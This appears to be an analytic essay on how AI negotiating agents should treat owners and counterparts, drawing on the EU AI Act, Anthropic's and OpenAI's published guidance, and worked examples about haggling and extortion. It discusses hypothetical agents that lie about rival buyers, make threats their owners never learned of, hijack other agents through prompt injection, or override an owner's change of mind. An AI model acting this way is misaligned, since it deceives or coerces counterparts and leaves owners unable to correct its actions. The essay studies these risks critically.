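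The EU's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Losing 30 on a bicycle is unlikely to count as significant harm, though giving up a home because a debt-collection agent was deceptive might. Neither law was written for negotiations between two AI agents. Both protect people's decisions, so it is unclear how far they help someone whose software made the decision.

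Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI that makes deals on people's behalf don't yet exist, as Colliander notes. An owner who orders an agent to blackmail someone can hardly shift responsibility to the software. But the legal gap is wider when an owner writes "get the most you can" and never learns that the agent made a threat, because crimes such as blackmail generally require intent.

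### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its general-access models. It asks Claude to negotiate much like a professional loyal to a client, being honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". Claude should be courteous to the other side's AI agent if that agent is courteous, and can treat an adversarial one with suspicion. It should treat instructions in the other side's messages as information rather than orders, which is also the right response to prompt injection.

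Claude's honesty standard is stricter than the lawyers'. Anthropic writes that Claude "should basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", and rules out even white lies. Claude may withhold information, so it doesn't have to reveal that the seller would take 220. It is less clear whether Claude may say "280 is the lowest I can go". The constitution exempts performative statements, which both sides know don't express the speaker's real view. Two professional negotiators may hear a claimed minimum that way, but many people on a marketplace would believe it, so on a cautious reading Claude may not say it.

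*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, deals with threats less directly. It defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. A credible threat works because the target reasons about it, so this definition may not cover it. Other passages do apply. Claude should resemble a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. It should also not help anyone make defamatory claims about real people, which rules out the seller's false accusations. But the seven hard constraints, which no instruction can lift, concern catastrophes and grave crimes and don't mention coercion in negotiation, so Claude has to weigh most threats case by case.

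Anthropic gives users firmer protection than counterparts. By default, companies that build on Claude can't have it manipulate users against their own interests through threats, false urgency or emotional pressure. A customer who chats with a shop's refund agent is a user, so this protection applies. If the customer sends an agent instead, the shop's Claude may treat that agent as an outside party, to whom it owes honesty and courtesy but not all the protections users get. Delegating could leave the customer less protected, probably without anyone intending it.

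OpenAI's rules are also moving towards broad principles. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, organises the company's guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. This could support loyalty to the client, which is the professional norm for lawyers, or giving some weight to the buyer's interests.

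Broad values leave the difficult cases open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they help little with hard cases. An order to invent a rival buyer is an easy case, while an order to mention an honest bad review when asking for a refund is a hard one. Published rules also describe only how developers intend their models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's concession that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

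More specific rules may be coming. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. Colliander's account of the report, which relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, covers haggling, customer-service disputes and salary offers. Anthropic has considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also weighing how often an agent should consult its principal and how suspicious it can be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The company declined to comment.

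Respecting a fair outcome could mean bargaining by fair methods, in which case Anthropic is refining professional loyalty. It could also mean avoiding lopsided results. The agent would then have to hold back against a confused counterpart even when its owner wanted as much as possible, and owners should know that before they sign.

### Four instructions

The targets imply different responses to orders a real owner might type. The table uses a weight of 0.5 for weighted concern and an even split for the fairness rule.

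| Instruction | Full loyalty | Professional loyalty | Weighted concern | Fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out for 280 | Obeys | Obeys, without lying about its authority | Obeys if over 83% of buyers would pay | Refuses and asks 250 |
| Invent a rival buyer | Obeys where the law allows | Refuses | May obey | May obey |
| Threaten bad reviews unless refunded | Obeys unless it is blackmail | Mentions only an honest review, and only for a refund the shop owes | Weighs the refund against harm to the shop | Has no answer |
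| Never pay an extorter | Obeys | Obeys | May pay anyway | May offer half |

Weighted concern and the fairness rule both need a separate ban on lying, because neither stops a seller's agent from inventing another buyer. The lie only moves money from the buyer to the seller, which is still a gain under weighted concern. Under the fairness rule, a fictitious offer of 240 shrinks the surplus to 60 and raises the "fair" price from 250 to 270.

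Reviews are the most awkward case, because a customer can have a good claim and still overreach. Suppose a shop owes a customer 300 and the customer's agent writes, "If we can't resolve this, I'll describe what happened in a review." If the description is accurate, the agent is asking only for what the shop owes and warning of something the customer is free to do anyway. Asking for 500 under the same warning makes the extra 200 a payment for not posting the review. eBay draws a similar line in its feedback extortion policy, which forbids buyers from threatening bad feedback to get something the original listing didn't include.

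An agent that gives weight to the other side's gains and losses can pay an extorter far too much. Suppose someone demands money from the agent's owner and threatens to post accusations that would cost the owner 50 and the poster 10. At a weight of 0.5, the agent counts the posting as a loss of 50 + 5, or 55. Paying *x* costs the owner *x* but gives the extorter the same amount, so the agent counts it as a loss of only half of *x*. It would pay up to 110 to prevent damage of 50 to its owner. The agent must therefore stop giving weight to the gains of anyone who is threatening its owner.

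### Making threats and resisting them

An agent that is banned from making threats can still resist them. It can refuse to pay, keep the messages as evidence, report the extorter and deal with someone else. None of these responses deprives an honest counterpart of anything it has a right to. A ban therefore need not let unscrupulous agents exploit those that follow it, which is an obvious worry about banning threats.

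Refusing also makes threats less profitable. Suppose the extorter demands 50, posts the accusations after every refusal at a cost of 10, and finds that a fraction *y* of targets pay. The average gain per target is 50*y* − 10(1 − *y*), so the extorter loses money if fewer than one target in six pays. An extorter who only bluffs loses nothing by making the threat, but targets can then refuse without being harmed.

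But refusals only deter extorters who know about them, and they deter less when the owner may step in and pay. If owners step in more than one time in six, threats become profitable again. A developer could help by stating publicly that its agents never pay unless the owner insists. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, but they make an exception where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation", as it would with extortion.

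Even if the agent resists, some extorters will carry out their threats, out of spite or to build a reputation for doing so, and the owner then suffers the full 50. Surrogate goals might reduce that damage, but they are still experimental. A hospital whose patients' records are at stake may reasonably decide to pay, so the owner should choose the agent's policy in advance. The agent also has to distinguish extortion from legitimate demands. A shop's agent that treats "refund me or I will sue" as blackmail would stonewall customers with valid claims.

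The ban deprives owners of the money they could have made by coercing people, but that is no reason to change what the agent is trained to do. Project Swap suggests that ruthlessness adds little in a friendly market, but its ruthless agents were also copies of Claude, so the result doesn't measure how much an agent willing to lie and threaten could win elsewhere.

### Overrides, secret limits and weaker agents

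Both developers want people to be able to correct and stop their models. KIberblick reports that under the new Model Spec, a model should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. An agent that ignored its owner's change of mind in order to look firm would be hard to reconcile with such rules. An owner who wants a real commitment can use tools outside the model, such as a deposit or a signed mandate that nobody can change until a set date.

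A user should be able to lock in an agent's refusal, so that it can't be reversed later, but not a threat. A seller who locks the price at 280 and regrets it loses a sale, but if the seller locks in a threat to post accusations, nobody can prevent the damage once the buyer refuses. Hard bargaining would then be the only tactic that delegation could make fully credible.

An honest agent also needs a policy on disclosing its limits. Liu's results show why it shouldn't volunteer the least its principal would accept. But if only agents with a firm limit say so, the buyer can infer from an agent's silence that the price can fall. The agent should therefore never discuss its authority. It can still say "The price is 280," which is true whether or not the seller would take less. A seller who wants the buyer to believe that 280 is final can prove it by showing the buyer the agent's mandate.

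None of these rules makes agents equally skilled. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that strong models could give expert bargaining to people who could never afford a representative, but could also widen the gap if it's mainly the best-resourced people who have them. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. These checks would help owners avoid bad agents, which matters because people in Project Deal didn't notice when they had one.

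A stronger agent could also have duties towards a weaker one while staying loyal to its own side. It should not use prompt injection, which hijacks the other agent instead of persuading it. It should ask about an obvious error, such as a misplaced decimal point, before accepting an offer. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound that it had meant per piece, and an English court would not let the buyer enforce the bargain because the buyer must have known about the mistake. But if the other agent has simply accepted a low price for the bicycle, the stronger agent can take the deal.

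A developer can set these duties only for its own models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by how much governance the agents share. When several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as on a marketplace, the operator could ban all participants from using threats and injections and suspend accounts that break the ban. No central authority can do this on the open internet, so a scrupulous agent there has to protect its owner mostly by refusing to comply with threats and injections.
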